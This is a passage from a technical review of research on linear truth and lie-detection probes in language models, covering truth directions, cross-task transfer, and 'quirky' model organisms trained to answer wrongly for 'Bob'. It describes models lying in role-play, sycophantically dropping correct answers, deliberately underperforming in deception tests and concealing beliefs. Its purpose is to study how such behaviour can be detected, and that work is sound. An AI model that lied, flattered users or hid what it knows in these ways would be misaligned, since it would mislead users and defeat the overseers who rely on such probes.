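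Difference in means usually had a stronger effect than logistic regression, especially in the 13-billion-parameter model, even though the methods were about equally accurate on the translations. Part of the gap may come from the scaling in step 2. If the logistic regression direction lies at an angle $\varphi$ to the difference in means, this scaling multiplies the length of its shift by $\cos\varphi$. The shift is then 71% as long as the difference-in-means shift at 45 degrees, and 17% as long at 80 degrees. Comparing shifts of equal length would help show how much of the advantage comes from the direction itself.

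The table also shows that transfer and intervention tests measure different things. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference-in-means probe fitted on both kinds of number comparison was 97% accurate on Spanish translations, yet shifting activations along its direction had effects of only 0.26 and 0.53. The direction fitted on "larger" comparisons alone had effects of 0.71 and 0.79, although that probe was less accurate on the same translations. A direction can therefore classify statements accurately without being the one that most affects the model's output.

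The likelihood direction, by contrast, doesn't reliably classify statements by truth, yet it produced effects of 0.70 and 0.54 in the 13-billion-parameter model. Marks and Tegmark found this surprising and suggested that it may be because likelihood closely matches truth on plain Spanish translations. So a large effect shows that a change along the direction influences the answer, but not that the direction represents truth.

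Negated translations would make a better test. Adding a truth direction to a false negated statement should still push the model towards "TRUE", whereas adding an association direction should push it towards "FALSE" if the model applies "not" afterwards. Marks and Tegmark measured the effects only on plain translations, where both directions should push the same way.

Interventions also don't show whether the direction represents truth or common belief. These experiments explicitly prompt the model to judge whether a statement is true or false, so the results don't establish that it uses the same direction when it writes an essay or answers a customer's question.

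### One direction for truth and one that flips

In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) explain the negation failures with two directions. The general truth direction, $t_G$, points from false to true for both plain and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction, $t_P$, points from false to true for plain statements and from true to false for negated ones. Fitting a probe only on plain statements gives a mixture of the two directions.

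They approximate each activation as

$$\hat{a} = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation for that dataset, $\tau$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. Least squares then finds the two directions that bring these approximations as close as possible to the actual activations.

With balanced data, the solution depends on only two vectors. The first is half the difference between the average true and average false activations for plain statements, and the second is the same quantity for negated statements. $t_G$ is the average of the two vectors, and $t_P$ is half the result of subtracting the second from the first. In the earlier example with $a = 3$, the two vectors are (1, 3) and (1, −3), so $t_G$ is (1, 0) and $t_P$ is (0, 3). *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) uses the same sum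 and difference, up to scale, with four versions of each fact.

In that example $t_P$ is the direction for association because, in simple statements, the product $\tau p$ always matches whether the city and country belong together. It is 1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −1 for both statements about Japan. We can't tell from the fit alone whether $t_P$ represents association or the truth value the statement would have without "not".

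Bürger and colleagues fitted the directions on six topics, including cities, translations, chemical symbols and scientific facts, mainly using layer 12 of the instruction-tuned LLaMA3-8B. On topics left out of the fitting data, $t_G$ separated true from false statements with an AUROC close to 1, whether the statements were plain or negated. The AUROC of $t_P$ was close to 1 for plain statements and close to 0 for negated ones. The pattern was similar in five other models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters.

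One truth direction for plain statements and another for negated ones could also describe the same plane. Bürger and colleagues prefer their version because true and false number comparisons separate along $t_G$ but not along $t_P$. They take this to mean that the model treats such comparisons as neither plain nor negated. The result could also arise if $t_P$ tracks association, since "fifty-one" and "sixty-seven" aren't associated the way Paris and France are.

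They also looked for further directions. After they removed variation unrelated to truth, two principal components accounted for more than 60% of what remained, and these closely matched $t_G$ and $t_P$. Adding German translations and statements joined by "and" or "or" did not produce a third prominent component. In the unprocessed activations, though, the same two components made up only about 10% of the variation, so a method without labels could easily pick up other features instead.

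Some information about truth lies outside the plane. When Bürger and colleagues removed both directions from the fitting data, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. Individual topics therefore seem to have their own features that correlate with truth. This is a good reason to fit probes on several topics at once, as Bürger and colleagues did.

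### From simple statements to lies

Bürger and colleagues' classifier, TTPD, uses $t_G$ and a separate direction that distinguishes plain from negated statements. They included the second direction because the two kinds of statement need slightly different thresholds. They compared TTPD with three other methods, all fitted on simple plain and negated statements.

| Method | Accuracy on new topics | Accuracy on lies and honest replies |
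|---|---|---|
| TTPD | 93.9% | 93.8% |
| Difference in means | 92.2% | 90.5% |
| Logistic regression | 94.6% | 79% |
| CCS | 84.8% | 73% |

Logistic regression did about as well as TTPD on new topics, so TTPD's fitting procedure wasn't necessary there. Including both plain and negated statements probably mattered more. The procedure made a larger difference for lies, although the scores for logistic regression and CCS varied a lot between fits, with standard deviations of 8 and 12 points.

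The lies came from 26 role-playing scenarios, each with two versions, one of which gives the model a reason to lie. In one scenario, for example, the model plays an estate agent who needs to sell a house that has termites in one version and no infestation in the other. LLaMA3-8B wrote four replies to each version, for 208 in total, and the probes read the last token of each reply.

The 94% figure covers only half of these replies. Lennart Bürger sorted them by hand and found 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies. Another 41 were ambiguous, and 63 didn't fit either category. TTPD's accuracy was 59% on the 18 ambiguous lies, such as an agent's reply admitting to a minor termite problem a year ago. It's fair to exclude replies that people can't classify, but a lie detector would also have to deal with half-truths.

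A probe might also detect the incentive to lie instead of the lie, because the model mostly lied when it had an incentive. Bürger and colleagues checked the replies in which the model had an incentive but was honest anyway. TTPD classified 82% of them as true on average, which counts against this explanation, but there were only six such replies, so they advise caution. The scenarios also state the relevant fact in the prompt, so a probe could do well by detecting that a reply conflicts with the prompt, without detecting conflicts with what the model learned in training.

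Most of TTPD's errors came from its threshold. Projections onto $t_G$ ranked the lies and honest replies almost perfectly, with an AUROC of about 1.00, but a threshold chosen on simple statements misclassified some lies. *Social Priors* (2026) estimated $t_G$ the same way on Qwen3-32B and also found that ranking statements well is easier than classifying them reliably. Across 15 models, its direction had a median AUROC of 0.96 on new statements, but at a 1% false-positive rate, the median true-positive rate was only 0.50.

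Bürger and colleagues did not shift activations along $t_G$ or $t_P$ to test whether the model uses these directions. They also acknowledge that other kinds of statement could reveal further directions.

### What wording alone can predict

A simple classifier can sometimes guess whether a statement is true from its wording, without any language model. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how much of the success of Marks and Tegmark's probes wording could explain. He trained classifiers on only the short sequences of letters and words in each statement and tested them on the same datasets as the probes.

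Within a single dataset, wording alone mostly didn't help a classifier tell true statements from false ones. Its accuracy was 46% on plain statements about cities and 45% on negated ones, for example. But it reached 97% to 99% on number comparisons, because a classifier can learn that a statement beginning "ninety-eight is larger than" is nearly always true. Even a high score from a probe fitted and tested on number comparisons is therefore very weak evidence that the probe reads truth.

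Transfer between datasets is a harder test for wording. The table compares Garg's classifiers with the difference-in-means probes of Marks and Tegmark.

| Fitting data | Test data | Wording only | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger" and "smaller" | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Plain and negated cities | Negated Spanish translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Plain cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
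| "Larger" | "Smaller" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The top two rows support Marks and Tegmark. Word patterns that a probe learns from number comparisons or city names are useless for Spanish vocabulary, so the probes must have used something the language model added.

The bottom row is less favourable. A classifier that learns which wordings make a "larger" statement true will get every "smaller" statement wrong, because the same two numbers in the same order now have the opposite label. The probe on the 13-billion-parameter model did almost exactly this, with an accuracy of 0.07. In the plot for the 70-billion-parameter model, the two kinds of comparison separated along a common direction, but a probe fitted on one kind had an accuracy of only 0.55 on the other, which is much better than 0.07 but close to guessing.

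On negated cities, a probe fitted on plain statements scored 0.37 with the larger model and 0.75 with the smaller one, which goes against the idea that such probes become more general as models grow. Garg's wording classifier scored 0.35, apparently because it had memorized some city-country pairs whose labels then flipped. A linear version of the classifier stayed near chance at 0.47. The similar scores of 0.35 and 0.37 therefore don't show that the probe was reading wording. It could have been reading association, which also inverts on negated cities.

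Beating the wording classifier isn't enough to show that a probe reads truth, since a language model also learns which words go together and what people commonly say. The strongest result in the table is the transfer from cities to negated Spanish translations, because wording gives no help there and both association and likelihood favour the wrong answer, though the probe could still be reading common belief.

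## Transfer across tasks and the question of one truth direction or many

Most of the evidence for a general truth direction comes from short factual statements, and later studies disagree about how far it generalizes. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) found that probes for different tasks have little in common. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that probes fitted on simple statements also work on exam questions, trivia and news summaries. These results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the two groups labelled different things.

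### Probes that predict a model's own mistakes

Azizian and colleagues used seven question-answering datasets: three on general knowledge (Natural Questions, SimpleQA and TriviaQA), one on reading comprehension (SQuAD), one on biology (BioASQ) and two of maths problems (SVAMP and GSM8K). The model being probed answered each question, and a second language model labelled the answer correct or incorrect by comparing it with a reference. The main results come from probes on the last-layer activations of Qwen 2.5 7B at the token that ends the answer. Results were similar for two other small models and for a layer three-quarters of the way through the network.

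Probes transferred well among the general-knowledge datasets but poorly between most other pairs, especially those involving biology or maths. The probes' directions followed the same pattern. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, was above 0.7 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions but below 0.5 for most pairs. Azizian and colleagues call these pairs nearly orthogonal, which is an overstatement, since a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. Two random directions in Qwen's 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

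They also fitted sparse probes, which give most dimensions a weight of zero. Most pairs of tasks shared less than 15% of their non-zero dimensions. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a sparse probe's choice among dimensions with overlapping information is partly arbitrary.

Azizian and colleagues found that a probe fitted on six tasks did substantially worse on a seventh than a probe fitted on the seventh itself. A mixture of 16 small neural networks did no better. Even the best combination of the six tasks' directions, found using labels from the seventh task, did worse than the seventh task's own probe. However, one linear probe fitted on all seven tasks was only slightly worse than seven separate probes.

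Poor transfer makes these probes hard to use safely. Azizian and colleagues aimed to accept at most 30% of wrong answers on a new task. With an ordinary threshold, the probes accepted 34% of wrong answers and 52% of correct ones, on average. The most cautious method of setting the threshold reduced these shares to 9% and 24%, so the probes rejected about three quarters of correct answers.

### From simple statements to questions and passages

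Bao and colleagues fitted their probes on true and false statements about the six topics that Bürger and colleagues had used. On negated statements, the probes generalized to more topics in more capable models, from none of the six in Llama 2 7B to all six in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B. They ran the remaining tests on Llama 3.1 8B, using layer 12:

- pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or"
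- MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with one correct and one incorrect answer to each question
- TriviaQA, with 20 answers per question that the model had written itself
- SciQ and BoolQ, where the answer depends on a passage in the prompt
- XSum, where a summary of a news article is either faithful or not

In most of these settings the probes did better than chance, and examples in the prompt usually helped. On MMLU, giving wrong answers in three of the five examples made almost no difference. The same kinds of probe scored 1.0 on the trained model but 0.50 to 0.58 on a copy with random weights, so they were relying on something the model had learned.

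Probes fitted on simple statements generally did better on MMLU than probes fitted on MMLU itself. One reason may be that MMLU provided only about 4,000 fitting examples for 4,096 dimensions, and with so few examples a linear probe can match nearly any set of labels.

Bao and colleagues count any AUROC above 0.5 as successful generalization in their tests of logical structure, which is a low bar. Their trivia experiment better shows how useful the probes are. Overall, 55.3% of the model's answers were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of all the answers, and 64.1% of those it accepted were correct, so it kept about 93% of the correct answers but rejected only about 35% of the wrong ones.

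### What low transfer can mean

If a probe fitted on geography fails on maths, the model may have no truth direction that covers both. It may also have one that the probe missed because something else predicted truth better in the geography data. Suppose a model's activations have three numbers:

1. The first is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, whatever the subject.
2. The second is a geography cue, which is 3 for true geography statements and −3 for false ones. In maths it is 3 or −3 at random.
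3. The third is a maths cue, which works the other way round.

A second model has the two cues but no general truth number, and each cue is 0 outside its own subject. The table compares difference-in-means probes on the two models.

| | Model with a shared direction | Model without one |
|---|---|---|
| Geography probe | (1, 3, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Maths probe | (1, 0, 3) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Cosine between them | 0.1 | 0 |
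| AUROC of the geography probe on maths | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| A direction that works on both subjects | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1) |

The probes have little in common in either model, and they transfer poorly. A single direction can separate true from false in both subjects in either model, but in the model without a shared truth direction, it is only the sum of two unrelated cues. So we can't tell which kind of model we have from either low transfer or the success of a probe fitted on all the tasks together.

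Testing a probe on a task left out of its training data is a better test, because a sum of old cues can't help with a new subject. But failing this test doesn't rule out a shared direction either, because a probe fitted on a few tasks still gives weight to their cues, which add noise on a new task. In the first model, a difference-in-means probe fitted on 40 subjects, each with its own cue, would reach an AUROC of about 0.84 on a new subject. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues that is consistent with this. In that study, probes fitted on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on other datasets, but probes fitted on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly.

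Azizian and colleagues fitted a probe on only six tasks and tested it on the seventh. They compared it with a probe fitted on the seventh task itself, which can use a cue specific to that task. A general probe would probably score lower than that one even if the tasks shared a truth direction.

Research on deception, which usually labels replies as deceptive or not, gives some evidence that ordinary probes can miss a shared signal. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) reports that a few principal components of the fitting data transferred almost as well as probes fitted on the target data. Measuring how well the components separated honest from deceptive text was not enough to identify the ones that transferred. A language model partly succeeded in identifying them by judging how interpretable each component was, without seeing the target data.

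High transfer can also mislead if the same surface cue appears in both datasets. In *Rift* (2026), a probe fitted on a small Qwen model's lies about geography had an AUROC of 1.000 on lies about science and history. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned the surface structure of the text, and did not test it on a different format.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying and colleagues suggest that both sides are partly right. They hypothesize that a model has some truth directions that work in almost every domain, some that work in only one, and others in between. A probe fitted on one domain would learn a mixture of these.

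They built datasets for five kinds of truth, mostly with claims written by Gemini 3 Pro:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | A judgement that an action is or is not wrong |

On Llama 3.3 70B, a probe fitted on any one of these domains worked well on the other four. The probes used layer 33 activations, averaged over the reply. They also transferred to some existing deception tests, which involve insider trading, role-play and deliberate underperformance.

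The same probes did little better than chance on two further datasets. The first tested sycophantic lying, in which a model gives up its own answer to agree with the user. Ying and colleagues asked science and maths questions from MMLU and recorded the model's answers. They then repeated each question with a user who gave a biography claiming expertise (for example, a PhD from Berkeley) and stated an answer. They counted the reply as a lie if the model switched from its original answer to a different one stated by the user. The honest comparison used the same question and biography, but the user stated the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both groups, so a probe that detects only agreement can't separate them.

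The model switched its answer only 8.5% of the time, and less often when it was confident. In some of these cases the user's expertise may have persuaded it, as the professor's answer may have done in Canavan and colleagues' experiments. If so, those replies were not lies. Restricting the data to confident or correct original answers gave similar results, which makes persuasion less likely but doesn't rule it out.

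For the other dataset, Ying and colleagues told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person and then supplied true or false statements. They labelled the true statements as lies, because the user expects falsehoods. A probe that tracked literal truth would have an AUROC near 0 with these reversed labels. Their probes scored about 0.55, so the prompt must have changed what they detected. In the opposite direction, a probe trained on this dataset had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth.

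One probe fitted on all the domains did well on all of them, and Ying and colleagues conclude that general truth directions exist. The example with geography and maths shows why this does not follow if "general" means more than a sum of separate cues. Also, because the labels are reversed for the dishonest prompt, the probe has to score true statements high after an ordinary prompt and low after the dishonest one, so it isn't reading literal truth.

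### How similar are two probes?

Ordinary cosine similarity counts every dimension equally, including those in which the activations hardly vary. Ying and colleagues instead weight each dimension by how much it varies in the test data. For two probe directions $w_A$ and $w_B$, their Mahalanobis cosine similarity is

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

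where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. For example, take the directions (1, 3) and (1, −3), and suppose that the first number has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1. The ordinary cosine is $(1 - 9)/10 = -0.8$, so the probes look almost opposite. The weighted version is $(100 - 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83$, because their disagreement is about a number that barely changes.

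This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between domains ($R^2 = 0.98$), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. In Azizian and colleagues' data, the ordinary cosine accounted for only 35%. Some probes with an ordinary cosine near zero transferred almost perfectly, such as the definitional probe, which had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical statements. A low cosine is therefore poor evidence that two tasks have separate truth directions, but this finding doesn't explain away the failed transfers that Azizian and colleagues measured directly.

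The 98% is less remarkable than it sounds. The measure divides the covariance between the two probes' scores on the test data by the product of their standard deviations, so it is just the correlation between the scores. If probe B is nearly perfect on its own domain and probe A's scores there correlate with B's, then A must also do well. Calculating the measure also requires a probe fitted on the target domain, so it can't be used to predict transfer to a task without labels.

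### Removing directions to see what remains

To separate general from specific directions, Ying and colleagues repeatedly removed directions from the activations of the 70-billion-parameter model:

1. Fit a probe on all domains together and remove its direction from every activation.
2. Fit another probe on what is left, remove that direction too, and repeat.
3. Do the same for groups of domains that still have directions in common.
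4. Fit a probe on each domain separately, using whatever information remains.

The first general direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on the logical claims to 100% on the insider-trading examples. Each direction from the last step worked on its own domain but was close to chance on the others.

In a second experiment, they used LEACE, a method that removes everything a linear probe could use to predict a given label. They erased the information about truth in one domain and fitted new probes on the others. These probes still worked perfectly on their own domains and transferred to some other domains, but failed completely on the rest. In a mathematical model of these results, most of the information lay in directions shared by three to six domains.

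Roger had also found many directions at right angles to each other that classify well, and Burns replied that they could all carry the same information. That doesn't explain a direction that is accurate in one domain and useless in the rest. But such a direction might not represent truth either. Gemini wrote most of the claims and their false versions, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that this may have left spurious patterns in the text. A baseline like Garg's, fitted only on wording, would help to show how many of the domain-specific directions pick up these patterns.

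Ying and colleagues also tested whether the directions affect a model's answers. They shifted the activations of Llama 3.1 8B along each direction while it processed a correct and an incorrect answer to each of 1,024 factual questions. Domain-specific directions raised the log of the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the incorrect answer's by 0.05 on average, which is an increase of about 5% in the ratio. The general direction lowered the log ratio by 0.07. Both effects are small, and they were close to zero on questions where the model had initially given the wrong answer a higher probability.

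Ying and colleagues offer two explanations for the general direction's failure. The general direction may be a sum of specific directions, and only those specific directions affect answers, or it may mix factual truth with sycophancy, which is irrelevant to these questions. The sycophancy direction did even more harm than the general one, which fits the second explanation.

### What chat training changes

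Post-training, which turns a base model into a chat assistant, seems to make models represent sycophantic lying less like other kinds of falsehood. In the base versions of the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, probes fitted on four kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophancy. The AUROC fell to 0.59 in the chat version of the smaller model and 0.62 in that of the larger one. Two Qwen models showed this drop only when Ying and colleagues penalized large probe weights more strongly.

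They suggest this might explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. The comparison shows that the two changes occur together, but not that one causes the other.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) interprets the failed transfer differently. It argues that lying and sycophancy share a component, which ordinary probes obscure by also fitting details of each task. On a Gemma model, transfer reached an AUROC of 0.83 when the probes used only the activations' shared component. This supports the view that ordinary probes had missed a shared direction, at least in Gemma. However, the directions for the two behaviours overlapped only partially, with cosines between 0.43 and 0.81 in the parts of the network most involved in both.

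### Depth, difficulty and instructions

Whether a truth direction seems general can depend on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi fitted probes at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, concentrating on the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B. A probe fitted on plain statements about cities was nearly perfect on new ones from layer 4 onwards, but in layers 4 to 10 its AUROC on negated statements was about 0. High accuracy on the kind of statement a probe was fitted on therefore isn't a good reason to choose a layer.

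They also measured the two directions proposed by Bürger and colleagues, one for truth in general and one that reverses for negated statements. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general one for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had used, each accounted for about 33%, and by layer 16 the general direction accounted for more. The two-direction account may therefore describe one stage of the model's processing more than a structure that holds across layers.

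Truth becomes readable at later layers for arithmetic than for facts, and it is less readable at every layer for harder tasks. The table gives the share of all variation in the activations at layer 25 that lies along each task's own truth direction.

| Task | Example | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fact | The city of Paris is in France | 17% |
| Negated fact | The city of Paris is not in Australia | 14% |
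| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany | 29% |
| Counting over two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille | 3% |
| Counting over five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany, from a list of five | 1% |
| One arithmetic operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | 1% |

Truth is thus much less salient in counting and arithmetic than in simple facts, so a method without labels would be more likely to miss it there. Probes fitted with labels also transferred poorly. One fitted on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, compared with 0.82 for a probe fitted on lists of five. The drop began at three cities. The model can probably judge a list of two by checking both cities, whereas a longer list requires counting.

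Probes sometimes transferred from arithmetic to facts. At layer 25, a probe fitted on sums with one operation averaged 0.96 on the first three tasks in the table. When the prompt asked whether the statement was correct and ended with "Answer:", the average rose to 1.0. Since equations and sentences about cities have little wording in common, this is good evidence for a shared direction on tasks the model can solve easily.

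On the factual tasks, probes fitted with the same instruction were almost at right angles to probes fitted without it. Leaving out "Answer" made the two sets of directions similar again, even with the question about correctness still in place. A meaningless sentence followed by "Answer:" also changed the directions, though less, and did not improve transfer. Poulis and colleagues' results are evidence that the request to judge the statement matters, but the effect also seems to require placing the probe after the answer cue.

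### When the target has less to find

A probe can also fail on new data because true and false statements are harder for any probe to separate there. Haller and colleagues found this on ten models by fitting new probes to reworded statements. With typos, stray punctuation and unusual word order, the probes' AUROC fell roughly in proportion to the rise in perplexity, which is high when text is hard for a model to predict. Translation into French or Spanish lowered AUROC even more, without measurably raising perplexity.

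Negation did not hurt their nonlinear probe's performance. This suggests that the probe Levinstein and Herrmann tested failed because it had learned the wrong feature, even though the activations contained a better one.

Haller and colleagues conclude that models have brittle knowledge, but the altered statements may instead be harder to understand. When they asked the model directly whether each statement was true, its answers also got worse as perplexity rose. The decline was no less steep when they included only questions the model had originally answered correctly, but it had answered those questions in their unaltered form. Machine translation can also change a statement's meaning.

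### Why the studies disagree

The five studies differ in almost every choice that could affect the result.

| Study | What the label records | Main model | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azizian and colleagues | Whether the model's own answer was correct | Qwen 2.5 7B | End of the answer, last layer |
| Bao and colleagues | Mostly whether a supplied statement or answer is true | Llama 3.1 8B | Final token, layer 12 |
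| Ying and colleagues | Whether a statement is true or a reply is honest | Llama 3.3 70B | Average over the reply, layer 33 |
| Poulis and colleagues | Whether a supplied statement is true | Llama 3.1 8B | Final token, every layer |
| Haller and colleagues | Whether a supplied statement is true | Llama 3.1 8B | Final token, best layer |

The label is probably the most important difference. A model can represent a statement supplied by a researcher, such as "Paris is in Japan", as false. But when a model answers a question wrongly, it often has no better answer and may represent the wrong one as true. A probe that read the model's beliefs perfectly would then miss the error. To predict such mistakes, a probe has to use something else, such as the model's confidence or the difficulty of the question.

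*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2026) supports this, finding that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge. Activations for wrong answers based on a misleading association looked much like those for correct answers, while answers without stored knowledge were easy to detect. A probe for recall would predict mistakes fairly well on several trivia datasets but would help little on maths problems, which is roughly the pattern Azizian and colleagues found.

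The label can't explain everything, because Bao and colleagues' probes, fitted on supplied statements, also worked on the model's own trivia answers. But trivia is similar to the facts in their fitting data, and Azizian and colleagues also found that probes transferred between general-knowledge tasks. Bao and colleagues tested whether a probe beat chance on a new task, while Azizian and colleagues compared it with a probe fitted on that task. A probe that scored 0.7 where a specially fitted probe scored 0.9 would pass the first test but fall well short in the second.

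Layers matter less here than they do for negation. Azizian and colleagues got similar results at three-quarters depth, close to where Poulis and colleagues found good transfer between simple facts and arithmetic. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tested whether the choice of layer explains poor transfer. Refitting deception probes at the best layer for the target data did not improve transfer on either of the two larger models. The average gap between transferred probes and probes fitted on the target data also grew, from 0.34 in the 12-billion-parameter model to 0.43 in the 27-billion-parameter one, so larger models don't always have more general directions.

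There is therefore good evidence of a shared truth direction for plainly stated claims that a model can judge easily, even claims as different as sums and city locations. For a model's own mistakes, sycophancy and deception, some evidence suggests that a shared direction exists but probes miss it, while other evidence suggests that there is none. None of the five studies applied both kinds of label to the same questions across a range of tasks. Doing so would show how much of the disagreement is about truth and how much is about predicting errors.

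## Models trained to answer against what they know

When a model makes an ordinary mistake, researchers can't tell from its answer whether it knew the correct one. They can reduce this uncertainty by training a model to give a particular wrong answer to questions it can otherwise answer correctly, then scoring a probe against both the true answer and the trained one. Researchers call a model deliberately trained to show a behaviour a model organism. Probes on the simplest of these models usually followed the truth, but detectors did much worse on models that had learned to conceal a habit or a belief.

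### Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" was in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was "Bob". They built 12 datasets of questions with two possible answers, each with its own rule for Bob's errors. These are four of them:

| Dataset | What decides the correct answer | What decides Bob's answer |
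|---|---|---|
| Addition | Whether the stated sum is right | Whether it equals the true sum with its first digit raised by one |
| Hemisphere | Whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere | Whether its longitude is above zero |
| Product reviews | Whether the review is positive | Whether it contains any of 2,000 positive words |
| Entailment | Whether one sentence implies or contradicts another | Whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never" |

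For example, "21 + 34 = 65" is false for Alice but true for Bob, while "21 + 34 = 57" is false for both.

Mallen and colleagues trained each of eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each dataset, for 96 trained models in total. They mostly used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small adjustment added to them. They then fitted probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. As in Jayabahu's ally trials, a probe fitted on Alice's prompts could learn either the correct answer or the model's answer, and testing it on Bob's shows which it learned.

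### How much of the truth the probes recovered

The results are shares of a gap in AUROC for the true answer. A last-layer probe fitted to copy Bob's answers on his prompts sets the floor, which averaged 0.53. A last-layer probe fitted on correct answers to Alice's prompts sets the ceiling, which averaged 0.89. The share recovered is

$$\frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

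so an AUROC of 0.85 on Bob's prompts recovers $(0.85 - 0.53)/(0.89 - 0.53)$, or 89% of the gap. In a stricter test, Mallen and colleagues fitted the probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's.

| Method | Alice to Bob | Alice's easy to Bob's hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 81% | 68% |
| Difference in means | 76% | 69% |
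| Difference in means, corrected for covariance | 73% | 60% |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89% | 75% |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs | 85% | 72% |
| CCS | 66% | 54% |
| PCA on pair differences | 66% | 54% |

The best method had an AUROC of about 0.79 on Bob's hard questions, where the ceiling was 0.87. This score should be read with some caution, because methods that use contrast pairs read the activations after an appended answer. The models had learned to produce Bob's errors one token earlier, and the training data contained no examples of that later position. Ordinary logistic regression reads the position where the model is about to answer, so it is a fairer test of a model answering wrongly, and it still recovered 81%.

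CCS did worse, even with the advantage of being fitted only on Alice's prompts, which requires knowing where the model is truthful. When Mallen and colleagues fitted CCS on all the prompts, as someone without that knowledge would, it recovered only 15% of the gap on Bob's hard questions, and PCA recovered 36%. One possible reason is that the mixed data contain another consistent feature for the methods to find, the answer the model is about to give. On Mistral 7B, mixing at least ten prompt formats also lowered CCS's score from 67% to about zero, while logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%.

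One advantage of CCS and PCA was that probes that worked well on Alice's easy prompts nearly always worked well on Bob's hard ones. Some supervised probes worked well on Alice's prompts but followed Bob's errors on his, which a user without correct labels for Bob's prompts wouldn't notice.

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) replicated the experiment in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, using Mamba, which is not a transformer, and a transformer of similar size. On Bob's hard questions, difference in means did best on both models, with AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.75. CCS reached 0.71 and 0.70, but fell to 0.54 on both when fitted on all the prompts. CCS was therefore weak on mixed data again, but the supervised methods ranked differently than in the original experiment.

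### Truth in the middle layers, Bob's answer near the end

Which answer a supervised probe gave depended largely on the layer. In early layers, the probes detected little of either the true answer or Bob's answer. In middle layers, logistic regression fitted on Alice's prompts usually gave the true answer on Bob's prompts. In later layers, the results became less predictable, and some probes gave Bob's answer.

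Mallen and colleagues therefore read the earliest layer where a probe achieves at least 95% of the best layer's improvement over guessing, measured on the kind of data the probe was fitted on. If the best layer has an AUROC of 0.90, they use the first layer that reaches 0.88. This rule needs no labels from Bob's prompts.

A likely explanation is that the model works out the correct answer first and turns it into Bob's answer later. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. The second is 0 in the middle layers. In the late layers, it becomes 3 if the model is about to answer "True" and −3 if it is about to answer "False".

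| | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Direction fitted on Alice's prompts | (1, 0) | (1, 3) |
| True statement that Bob calls false | (1, 0) | (1, −3) |
| Score of that statement | 1 | −8 |

The late probe inverts even though the first number still encodes the truth. Mallen and colleagues' results are consistent with this. A last-layer probe they fitted on Bob's prompts with the correct labels had an AUROC of 0.862, almost the same as the 0.867 they found with Alice. Jayabahu's inverted probe also read the last layer, so it may have failed in the same way.

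Bob's arithmetic errors could leave the truth in the activations simply because a model has to find the true sum before it can raise the first digit. But Bob's other rules don't require the correct answer. For example, a model can check a city's longitude without working out its hemisphere. The best method still recovered 92% of the gap on hard hemisphere questions, 92% on reviews and 86% on entailment. The light training probably left much of the original processing intact.

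Probes fitted to predict Bob's answers on his prompts also tended to predict them on Alice's prompts, where the model answers correctly. The activations therefore seem to contain both the true answer and Bob's, each in a form that a linear probe can read. Mallen and colleagues doubt that this extends to every character a model can simulate, because the activations have limited room and the model was trained with only two characters.

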